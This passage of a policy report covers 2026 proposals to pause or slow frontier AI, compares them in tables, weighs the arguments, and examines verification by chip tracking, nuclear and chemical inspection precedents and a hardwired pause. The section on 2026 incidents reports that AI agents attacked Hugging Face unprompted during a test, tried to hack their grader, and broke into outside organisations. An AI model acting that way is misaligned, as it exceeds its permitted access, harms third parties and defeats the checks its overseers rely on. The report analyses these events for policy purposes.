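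Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) addressed that problem on 30 November by outlining American legislation. The outline focuses on the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors with little or no human help. The proposals, summarised in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), would require companies to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, not just before selling it. After finishing a significantly more powerful model, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait. Congress could also limit the computing that companies use to raise capabilities or, as Amodei prefers, forbid them to train and deploy models above a certain capability without adequate safeguards.

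The waiting period would matter more as AI research sped up. If building a new model took 300 days, a 90-day wait would lengthen each generation by less than a third, because people and older models could keep working during it. If automated research cut the building time to ten days, the wait would take up most of each generation. With a 90-day wait, at most about four generations a year could each help build the next, however fast the machines worked. But the rule depends on what counts as "significantly more powerful", so many small improvements might escape it, as they might escape Article VIII of the draft treaty.

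Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a different proposal a few hours later, calling for flexible limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had controlled the risks of one level before moving to the next. They suggest measuring the level by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their models hard to compare. UA.News notes that the proposal does not specify what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

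The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks neither company goes far enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The US government would then try to negotiate an international slowdown, possibly similar to the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If China refused and was determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume work as slowly as it could without losing to China.

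| Proposal | What would have to stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Musk, September 2026 | Possibly the release of some new capabilities | Not stated |
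| Amodei, November 2026 | Using a much stronger new model to build the next one | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Training and deploying models above set capabilities | Until adequate safeguards are in place |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Moving to a higher level of capability | Until the company has controlled the risks of that level |
| Ansari, November 2026 | Advanced AI development, and superintelligence altogether | Not stated for the pause. The ban has no stated end |
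| Lifland, December 2026 | AI research and development | While governments negotiate a slowdown |

Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, adds that Amodei's strategy of competing at the frontier makes sense only if careful management can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Amodei believes it can, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

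### What the 2026 incidents changed

In July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Nobody had told them to attack it. Amodei writes that they also tried to hack the program grading their work. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

Both companies then stopped some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra*, it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. On 31 August Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for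 several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused more training and testing of its most capable models after new incidents. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards.

These pauses did interrupt research, but each company set its own terms and could end its pause without anyone's permission. Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the delay is meant to improve the model's security and alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) and that no incident prompted it. Smaller experiments continue, and the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work.

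For 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research on making models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check any of this, since they never saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing prospectus. The disclosure makes the delay more likely to be real, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. How much Anthropic is giving up remains unclear. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, a six-week delay would use up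 roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead.

The incidents seem to have changed what company leaders are willing to do more than what they believe. Altman and Amodei had already signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, while their companies continued to race. Three years later they were willing to accept outside evaluators and brief interruptions. Amodei says he changed his mind because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

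Governments changed their positions less. The accord's promise to stop models from hacking is probably a response to the incidents, and the US–China channel for reporting them may be too. But a presidential order had already set up voluntary government checks on new models in June, before the Hugging Face attack, according to Crowell & Moring. Trump refused to slow down two months after the attack and repeated his opposition to controls in November. No government has made a binding commitment to restrict research because of the incidents.

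### Public opinion

People in many countries worry about AI, but few surveys ask whether governments should halt research. In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Across those countries, a median of 34 percent were more concerned, 16 percent were more excited, and 42 percent felt both equally. Half of Americans were more concerned, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. These figures don't measure support for a halt, because someone who worries about losing a job may give the same answer as someone who fears human extinction.

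Large majorities favor caution when the questions are more specific. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if development slowed, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI, and 64 percent thought nobody should develop it at all, or not until scientists had proved it safe and controllable. In Britain, YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults in January 2025 for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60 percent supported a law against developing AI smarter than humans.

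Two of these surveys came from organisations that favour restrictions, and their questions did not ask people to weigh a ban against slower medical progress or a Chinese lead in AI. Gallup's question did mention a drawback, which makes its result stronger evidence, but it concerned slower development, which is much milder than a halt. All of the surveys predate the 2026 incidents, so they cannot show whether those incidents changed opinion.

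Public opinion appears more favourable to AI in China than in the United States. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese respondents were more urban and educated than the population as a whole. Even so, Chinese leaders probably face less public pressure to halt AI than American leaders.

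### The case against a halt

A long halt could lead to many preventable deaths. Amodei thinks AI could help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, about 30 million more people would die for each year of delay.

Advocates of a halt answer that human extinction would kill more than 8 billion people. On those figures, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive than would die because of it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Counting future generations would lower that threshold. Allowing doctors to use existing models and specialised medical AI during the halt would also lower it, because less of the benefit would be lost. A very long halt is harder to justify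 on the same figures, because ten years would have to reduce the risk by nearly 4 points, and the later years might add little if researchers had already learned what they could from existing models.

A serious difficulty is that those researchers might not learn enough. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach anyone how to control dangerous ones. He considers today's models a "gold mine" for such research. One could argue that the same problem will return, and that methods developed on today's models will fail on much stronger ones. That would be a reason to advance in small steps with long waits between them, which is the purpose of OpenAI's levels. It would also be a reason not to take the next step if nobody could tell in advance whether the methods would work.

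A halt could also reward whoever cheats. If American companies stopped for two years while Chinese ones secretly continued, the Americans would lose their 6-to-12-month lead, and Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a strong argument against a long halt by one country. It is weaker against a joint halt, which would restrict China too, but only if each side could detect violations early. Unlike Amodei, Lifland sees the short lead as a reason to seek an agreement, because if safety takes many years, the United States cannot gain enough time alone when it is only months ahead.

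Enforcement could concentrate power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies to write the rules and exclude smaller ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A full halt would need stronger powers than the law Amodei proposes, including some control over who may own many chips. Governments might also exempt their own armed forces and intelligence agencies, and so keep the most powerful AI for themselves.

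The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that companies are capturing regulators. According to UA.News, he argues that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly. Supporters of a halt can add that an unrestricted race also concentrates power in the few companies that can afford the largest models. Neither argument shows that the enforcers of a halt would behave well. An agreement could limit what inspectors may see and require governments to renew enforcement powers regularly, but a government that wanted to abuse those powers might ignore the limits.

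Finally, the danger may not be real or near. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They would rather make society resilient, for example by improving computer security, than restrict who can build AI. They think restrictions would concentrate the technology among a few and leave everyone else unprepared if the restrictions failed.

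The Hugging Face attack is evidence against part of this view, because it shows that AI agents can cause harm outside their assigned task before society has gone through the slow process of adopting them. But nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, though this is a forecast that the incident did not prove. A sceptic could still accept a rule forbidding only models that exceed a stated capability and lack adequate safeguards. If such models are decades away, the rule will restrict very little until then.

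## Physical bottlenecks, inspection and AI chips

When research depends on a scarce material or machine that is hard to hide, inspectors can count that input instead of judging what each scientist intends.

Controlling a physical input works best if the research cannot proceed without it and only a few factories make it. It also helps if the input is expensive, so that buyers keep records, and if using it takes a large building or a lot of electricity. The input also must not reproduce. Bomb-grade uranium has nearly all of these features, AI chips have most of them, and bacteria have almost none.

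### Nuclear safeguards

Even with a good design, a state cannot build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosion, and raising that share takes an expensive plant. Plutonium is made in reactors.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. These checks, called safeguards, begin when each state declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors compare each design with the plant as built, because an extra pipe could let material out unrecorded.

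The plant's operator then keeps accounts, as a shop does for its stock. Suppose a plant starts the month with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. It should have 110 left. If it measures only 108, the other 2 kilograms may be stuck in the pipes, someone may have taken them, or the measurements may be wrong. The agency assumes that a state could make a bomb from 8 kilograms of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

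Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count, weigh and sample nuclear material. They visit about once a month where a state holds separated plutonium, which it could quickly turn into a bomb, and about once a year where it holds only low-enriched uranium. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

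Accounting alone is too imprecise for the largest plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. The cameras and seals help to compensate for this uncertainty.

Iraq exposed a more serious weakness. In practice, the agency inspected only what states declared. In the 1980s inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings on the same site and at undeclared plants. Their main method separated uranium with large electromagnets. The United States had used it during the Second World War and then abandoned it as wasteful, so few people were looking for it.

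After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying away the magnets from Iraq's enrichment machines. The episode shows the strength and the limits of relying on physical equipment. Iraq could not hide the machines once inspectors were free to look for them, but it had kept them secret for years while inspectors worked nearby.

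In 1992 the agency's board confirmed that the agency could demand to inspect undeclared sites, and in 1997 it approved a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must also declare their uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and research on nuclear fuel production, even if that research uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium. In 2003 they found enriched uranium particles in an Iranian workshop, even though Iran had refurbished it before letting them take samples.

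The Additional Protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force. Iran applied it provisionally but stopped in February 2021.

### Biological weapons and the missing inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union, a permanent member, helped write the convention and signed it in 1972. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat to make the weapons the convention banned.

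An inspector would have had little to count, because a state can destroy its stock of bacteria and regrow it from a single vial. A bacterium that divides every half hour has about a million descendants after ten hours. The steel tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax.

Biopreparat ran dozens of sites. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, later said that a plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production. Western governments had suspected a weapons programme since at least 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and many Western scientists found this plausible.

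Proof of the programme came from defectors and site visits. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In January 1991, under a special arrangement between the three governments, British and American experts visited four sites and saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work. Alibek defected in 1992. Despite its size, Biopreparat had operated for about 15 years before a senior insider reached the West.

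In 1995 members of the convention began negotiating an inspection system. A draft of about 200 pages was ready by 2001. It would have required states to declare certain laboratories and accept random visits, and allowed members to request investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft that July. It argued that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheater, and that their visits could expose American companies' secrets and the country's defences against biological attack.

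Weeks later *The New York Times* reported that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment to test whether anyone would notice. The factory made only harmless bacteria. The project supported the American claim that small plants are hard to find, but it also gave other states a reason to suspect that Washington wanted to keep inspectors away from its own projects. The negotiations collapsed, and members have not adopted an inspection system since.

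### Short-notice inspections for chemical weapons

Chemical weapons fall between the nuclear and biological cases. Their ingredients have many industrial uses, but they do not reproduce, and an arsenal requires tonnes of them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons therefore inspects declared stockpiles and, in a normal year, about 240 industrial sites.

The convention's most powerful tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand that inspectors visit any site in another member's territory, whether or not that country has declared it. The host may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. It cannot refuse, and the organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The host may cover sensitive equipment and limit which rooms the inspectors enter. It can also wait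 up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country before letting them into the site.

No state has used this right since the convention took effect in 1997, although Syria gave other members good reason to. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but left out others. Investigators later blamed its air force for further chemical attacks. Other members relied on special missions to investigate, which needed more cooperation from Syria than an inspection under this right would have. After the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the organisation said more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, far more than Assad had declared.

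Members have several reasons not to request an inspection. One that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and seem to clear the accused. The request might reveal how the accuser got its information, and the accused could demand an inspection in return. The accused could also use the 108 hours to remove evidence. The unused right to request an inspection may still deter some violations, but nobody can tell how many.

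The draft AI treaty also provides for challenge inspections, but the United States and China would have to approve them by consensus, so either country could apparently block inspections of its own sites. Under the chemical convention, a single council member cannot stop an inspection. A 108-hour delay would help an AI cheater less than a chemical one, because a laboratory can wash away most traces of a small batch of nerve agent in that time, while moving thousands of chips out of a data centre would be slow and conspicuous.

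### From lithography machines to data centres

Making an AI chip begins with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuits on a disc of silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes commercial machines that use it, and ASML depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Each machine travels in containers that fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to an article in Mint.

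Chipmakers then print the processors, test them, and package them with fast memory. Server companies assemble the results into racks, which go to data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe how few companies control the main steps:

| Step | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML |
| The most advanced processors | TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of them |
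| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Joining processors to memory | TSMC dominates |

A regulator that controlled any one of these steps could limit the number of new AI chips in the world. *AI breakout time*, a proposal for enforcing a pause, adds that lithography machines make a better checkpoint than finished chips because a $400 million purchase is much easier to trace than a $40,000 one. A government that wanted to replace ASML would also have to develop its own advanced lasers and optics, whose supply chains others could watch.

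Taiwan complicates any treaty, because China claims the island and most states do not recognise it as a country. Scher and colleagues suggest following a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts International Atomic Energy Agency inspections through an agreement that also includes the United States.

Tracking chips already sold is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Epoch had matched only 15 percent of the chips to particular buildings, though it looked just for large sites and used only public information. Governments could order companies to report where the rest are.

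Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. The United States restricts sales of its best chips to China, but the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. *The Closing Window* warns that governments might also stockpile chips before a treaty took effect, or refuse to count those in military data centres.

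China is building its own supply chain for AI chips. According to PauseAI's campaign page *Building the Pause Button*, the Chinese company SMIC could make AI chips in 2024 with a process about three years behind the leading one, but a large share of them were faulty. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, planned to make about 600,000 units of its main AI chip in 2026. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet produced a working chip. If China succeeds, threats to cut off the supply of Dutch machines will be much less effective, and inspectors will need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

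### The limits in the draft AI treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft would limit the size of training runs and the number of chips anyone could hold without inspection. Developers could do runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP freely, but would need permission for larger ones, and runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal. Many existing models were trained with more compute than the upper limit, so the draft would also ban training them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

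These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, three times as much as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues chose low numbers because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and because they wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms. They call the figures guesses that need further study.

The draft treaty would restrict any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, states would have to move every such group into declared facilities and register the chips' location and serial numbers. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials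 had witnessed their destruction. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

The treaty's technical body would coordinate the monitoring, but neither the United States nor China would have to trust it completely. Inspectors from both countries would be present at any facility planning a run that needs permission, and both would have to approve the run in writing. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. A factory that could not accept monitoring would have to stop making AI chips.

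None of this would begin at once. Scher and colleagues describe six stages as one possible path:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, publish limited data about their chips, and begin research on verification.
2. They open secure communication channels, tell each other where their data centres are, and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to monitor chips.
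4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on safety and the likely social effects of superintelligence.
6. States build superintelligence once they consider it safe.

The incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026 resembles a small part of the second stage.

### How many chips a violation takes

Whether inspectors can enforce such limits depends on how many chips a cheater would need to hide. Suppose that a chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100, and that training uses 40 percent of that capacity. In a day it does

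10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP

A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days. A run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about what Epoch AI estimates xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025, takes about 14.5 million chip-days.

| Chips | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time for 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |
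| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about two years rather than five. They assume that developers keep the chips busier and use less precise arithmetic, which lets the same chip work about twice as fast. By either estimate, breaking the rules with an unregistered group of 16 chips would be slow.

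A group of 1,000 chips would be a much greater concern. It could do an illegal run in a month, but it is only 0.005 percent of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch counted, so a register could be 99.99 percent complete and still omit it. A hidden run at the scale of Grok 4 would take 100,000 chips, about 0.5 percent of the world's stock, for almost five months. A much less accurate register would be enough to rule that out.

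Lowering the limit keeps models less powerful and leaves a wider margin of safety, but it makes enforcement harder because inspectors must find smaller violations. Many claims that a halt would be easy to verify assume that a cheater wants to overtake the best existing models, so they are weaker when applied to the draft's much lower limits.

Smaller hidden sites are also harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding undeclared chips would be the first part of such a treaty to fail as dangerous models came to need less computing. The largest data centres are visible from space, and their electricity supply and cooling equipment are hard to disguise. Smaller ones look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are far more of those to check, so inspectors would have to rely more on sales records, tax returns and informants.

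Controlling new chips makes this search easier over time. If every new chip went straight to a monitored building, a secret stock could only shrink as its chips wore out. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* reports technical estimates that heavily used chips last one to three years. If a third of a hidden stock failed each year, 100,000 chips would fall to about 30,000 after three years. But cloud companies assume a lifespan of five or six years in their accounts, and a government could keep spare chips in storage, where they would hardly wear.

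### Checking how chips are used

Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to distinguish training from inference. In training, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, every chip has to share its results with the others before the next step can begin. Inference on an existing model usually needs much less communication between distant chips. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between groups of chips, which would let a company serve customers but make large-scale training impractical with 2025 methods.

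Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not been through formal peer review, asked how a state could prove that it was following rules on large-scale AI without revealing its models or data. They divided the task into confirming that declared work was genuine and legal, accounting for all the capacity of known data centres, and ruling out hidden ones. They then reviewed earlier research, interviewed 18 experts, and described six layers of verification:

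| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip records what it has run, for confidential analysis | Needs research, and some existing chips might need replacing |
| Network taps | A device that both sides have examined checks the data passing between chips | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the electricity used with the work declared, and rerun samples of it | Could fit existing chips, but needs research and trusted computers |
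| Whistleblower schemes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Each state watches the others with its own agencies | Already in use for other treaties |

Inspectors could use job records and power meters together to check a company's claims about a data centre. Suppose the company declares that the data centre spent the week answering customers' questions. Inspectors choose a few of the recorded jobs at random and repeat them on a separate computer that both sides trust. If the results match, the records for those jobs are probably genuine. The inspectors then estimate how much electricity all the declared jobs should have used. If the meters show much more, the data centre also did work that the company didn't declare.

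Several layers together could catch many more violations than one. If each layer independently had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, three layers would catch 87.5 percent of violations and six would catch 98.4 percent. In the earlier compliance model, deterring a state that gained 1,000 from a secret breakout required a 96 percent chance of detection. On these made-up figures, the three layers that rely on people would not deter that state, but all six would.

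Real layers would not be fully independent. A government that isolated its secret project's staff would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and foreign spying at once. Biopreparat's long secrecy also suggests that 50 percent may be too high for closed societies, at least over a few years. Baker and colleagues say that a government could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip features that could withstand a capable state worried about being caught.

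Until then, the draft treaty would rely on inspectors at the site. If they could not be confident about how the chips were used, the owner would have to switch them off. A shutdown is easy to verify, but the owner loses the income from inference, which makes the treaty less attractive to join. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to the use of thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. It would therefore not reliably catch an illegal run of the smallest size in the draft.

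### The hardwired pause

A different approach is to change the chips so that they cannot train new models. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities and other institutions in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years in a working paper. Two of them, the Berkeley professors William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

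Factories would stop making chips useful for training frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Governments would register and monitor existing training chips, then phase them out as replacements arrived. People could keep using approved models throughout. Scientists might still train models for research at a few internationally supervised sites.

The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other is pausing, and that a cheater would have to work on an enormous scale. Fithian says that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. The assumption about scale is reasonable for a state trying to pass the frontier in the first years of a pause, but it weakens as better algorithms reduce the number of chips required.

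The most restrictive type of inference-only chip has a particular model's weights built permanently into the silicon, so the owner cannot change them. The Canadian company Taalas already designs such chips, and the American chipmaker AMD has agreed to buy the company. A more flexible chip could load different approved models but block operations that training needs. Its security would be harder to guarantee, because training and inference use much of the same arithmetic, and a state that owned the chips could spend years looking for a way around the block.

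Inference-only chips may also make economic sense. According to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026), generating text needs a lot of memory but little calculation, and leaves the arithmetic units of an ordinary AI chip more than 90 percent idle. A chip with less arithmetic capacity and more memory could serve the same customers more cheaply and would be worse at training.

Analysts interviewed for Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* considered chips with one model built in too inflexible for most companies, because switching models would mean replacing the hardware. They were discussing a market in which new models appear every few months, and a pause would remove much of their objection. However, a software update could not fully correct a dangerous flaw found in a built-in model.

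In their article for Mint, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. Governments would need to count nearly all existing training chips and strictly monitor factories. Leaders might lack the patience to continue for years. Companies with approved models could also become monopolists, because nobody could train a competitor. Governments would then have to limit what those companies could charge or do.

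The plan has an advantage over monitoring alone. If a state left a treaty that relied on inspectors and slow cables, it could reconnect its chips and start training within weeks. If it left after a hardwired pause had replaced most of the old stock, it would first have to make and install new training chips, which would take much longer and give others time to respond.

A hardwired pause would not stop AI systems from doing research. Holliday argues that existing models could not improve themselves by training successors on inference-only chips. But the models could still look for better training methods, and cheap inference would let companies run many more copies of them. Anyone with a hidden stock of training chips could use any methods the models found, and so could every developer once the pause ended. Scher and colleagues consider it much harder to verify that an existing model is not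 doing forbidden research than to verify that nobody is training a new one.

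## Algorithms and data, which leave little trace

An inventory will show that a chip has been stolen from a data centre, but it won't show that a training method has been copied, because the original is still there. Researchers can also carry a method in their heads to another employer or country, because many of the ideas that make AI cheaper to train are short enough to explain in a conversation.

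Even a well-kept secret loses its value when someone else makes the same discovery. Between 1970 and 1974, three employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography. The agency kept it secret until 1997, but American academics discovered it independently within a few years and published it, so by 1997 the method was already protecting purchases on the internet.

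### American controls on cryptography

After the Second World War the United States put encryption on its list of munitions, alongside tanks and missiles, so nobody could export it without a licence. American agencies read other countries' messages, and officials feared that good encryption would stop them. The rule was fairly easy to enforce while encryption required machines that few people except soldiers and diplomats wanted.

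Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a paper proposing that each person have a public key, which anyone could use to encrypt a message, and a private key to decrypt it. In 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a practical way to do this, known as RSA, and published it in a journal the next year.

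A small example shows how little there was to smuggle. Multiplying the prime numbers 3 and 11 gives 33. The public key is 33 and 3, and the private key is 33 and 7. To encrypt the number 4, a sender raises it to the power of 3 to get 64, divides by 33, and keeps the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone who knows the two primes can work out the private key, but real keys use primes with hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a quick way for an ordinary computer to recover them from their product.

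The government could still control products. In the early 1990s American companies could readily export only weak encryption, usually with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> (about 1.1 trillion) possible values. In 1995 a French student used idle computers to try them, and in eight days he decrypted a message from the export version of the Netscape browser. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys in the American version would have taken 2<sup>88</sup> times as long.

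Software was much harder to contain than machines. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether he had broken the export law, then dropped the case. The rules covered a program on a disk but generally not the same program in a printed book. Supporters therefore printed the code of later versions, and volunteers in Europe scanned it into computers.

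The Clinton administration tried a compromise in April 1993. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced a voluntary programme to make telephone calls more private while meeting "the legitimate needs of law enforcement". The programme's main product, the Clipper chip, encrypted calls strongly but let the government obtain a copy of each chip's key with legal authorisation. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose calls American officials could decrypt. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a way to use the chip's encryption while disabling the government's access. The project had ended by 1996.

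Meanwhile Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he had devised. He had described it in a mathematical paper, in source code (a program as programmers write it), and in plain English instructions. The department said all three needed a licence. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal district court held that source code is speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment to the US Constitution.

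That November, President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. The White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996) attributes the change to the spread of encryption in civilian life and the value of the market to the American economy. Clinton kept the controls on source code but said they applied because of its "functional capacity", meaning what a computer could do with it, rather than any information it conveyed. Posting the code on a website that foreigners could reach still counted as exporting it.

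A Ninth Circuit panel rejected this argument in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (May 1999). The majority opinion compares cryptographic source code to mathematical equations and concludes that code keeps its protection even though a computer can run it. The judges objected especially to the licensing procedure, which gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no deadline for applications that went to the president, and allowed no court to review a refusal. A scheme with short deadlines and quick access to a judge might have survived.

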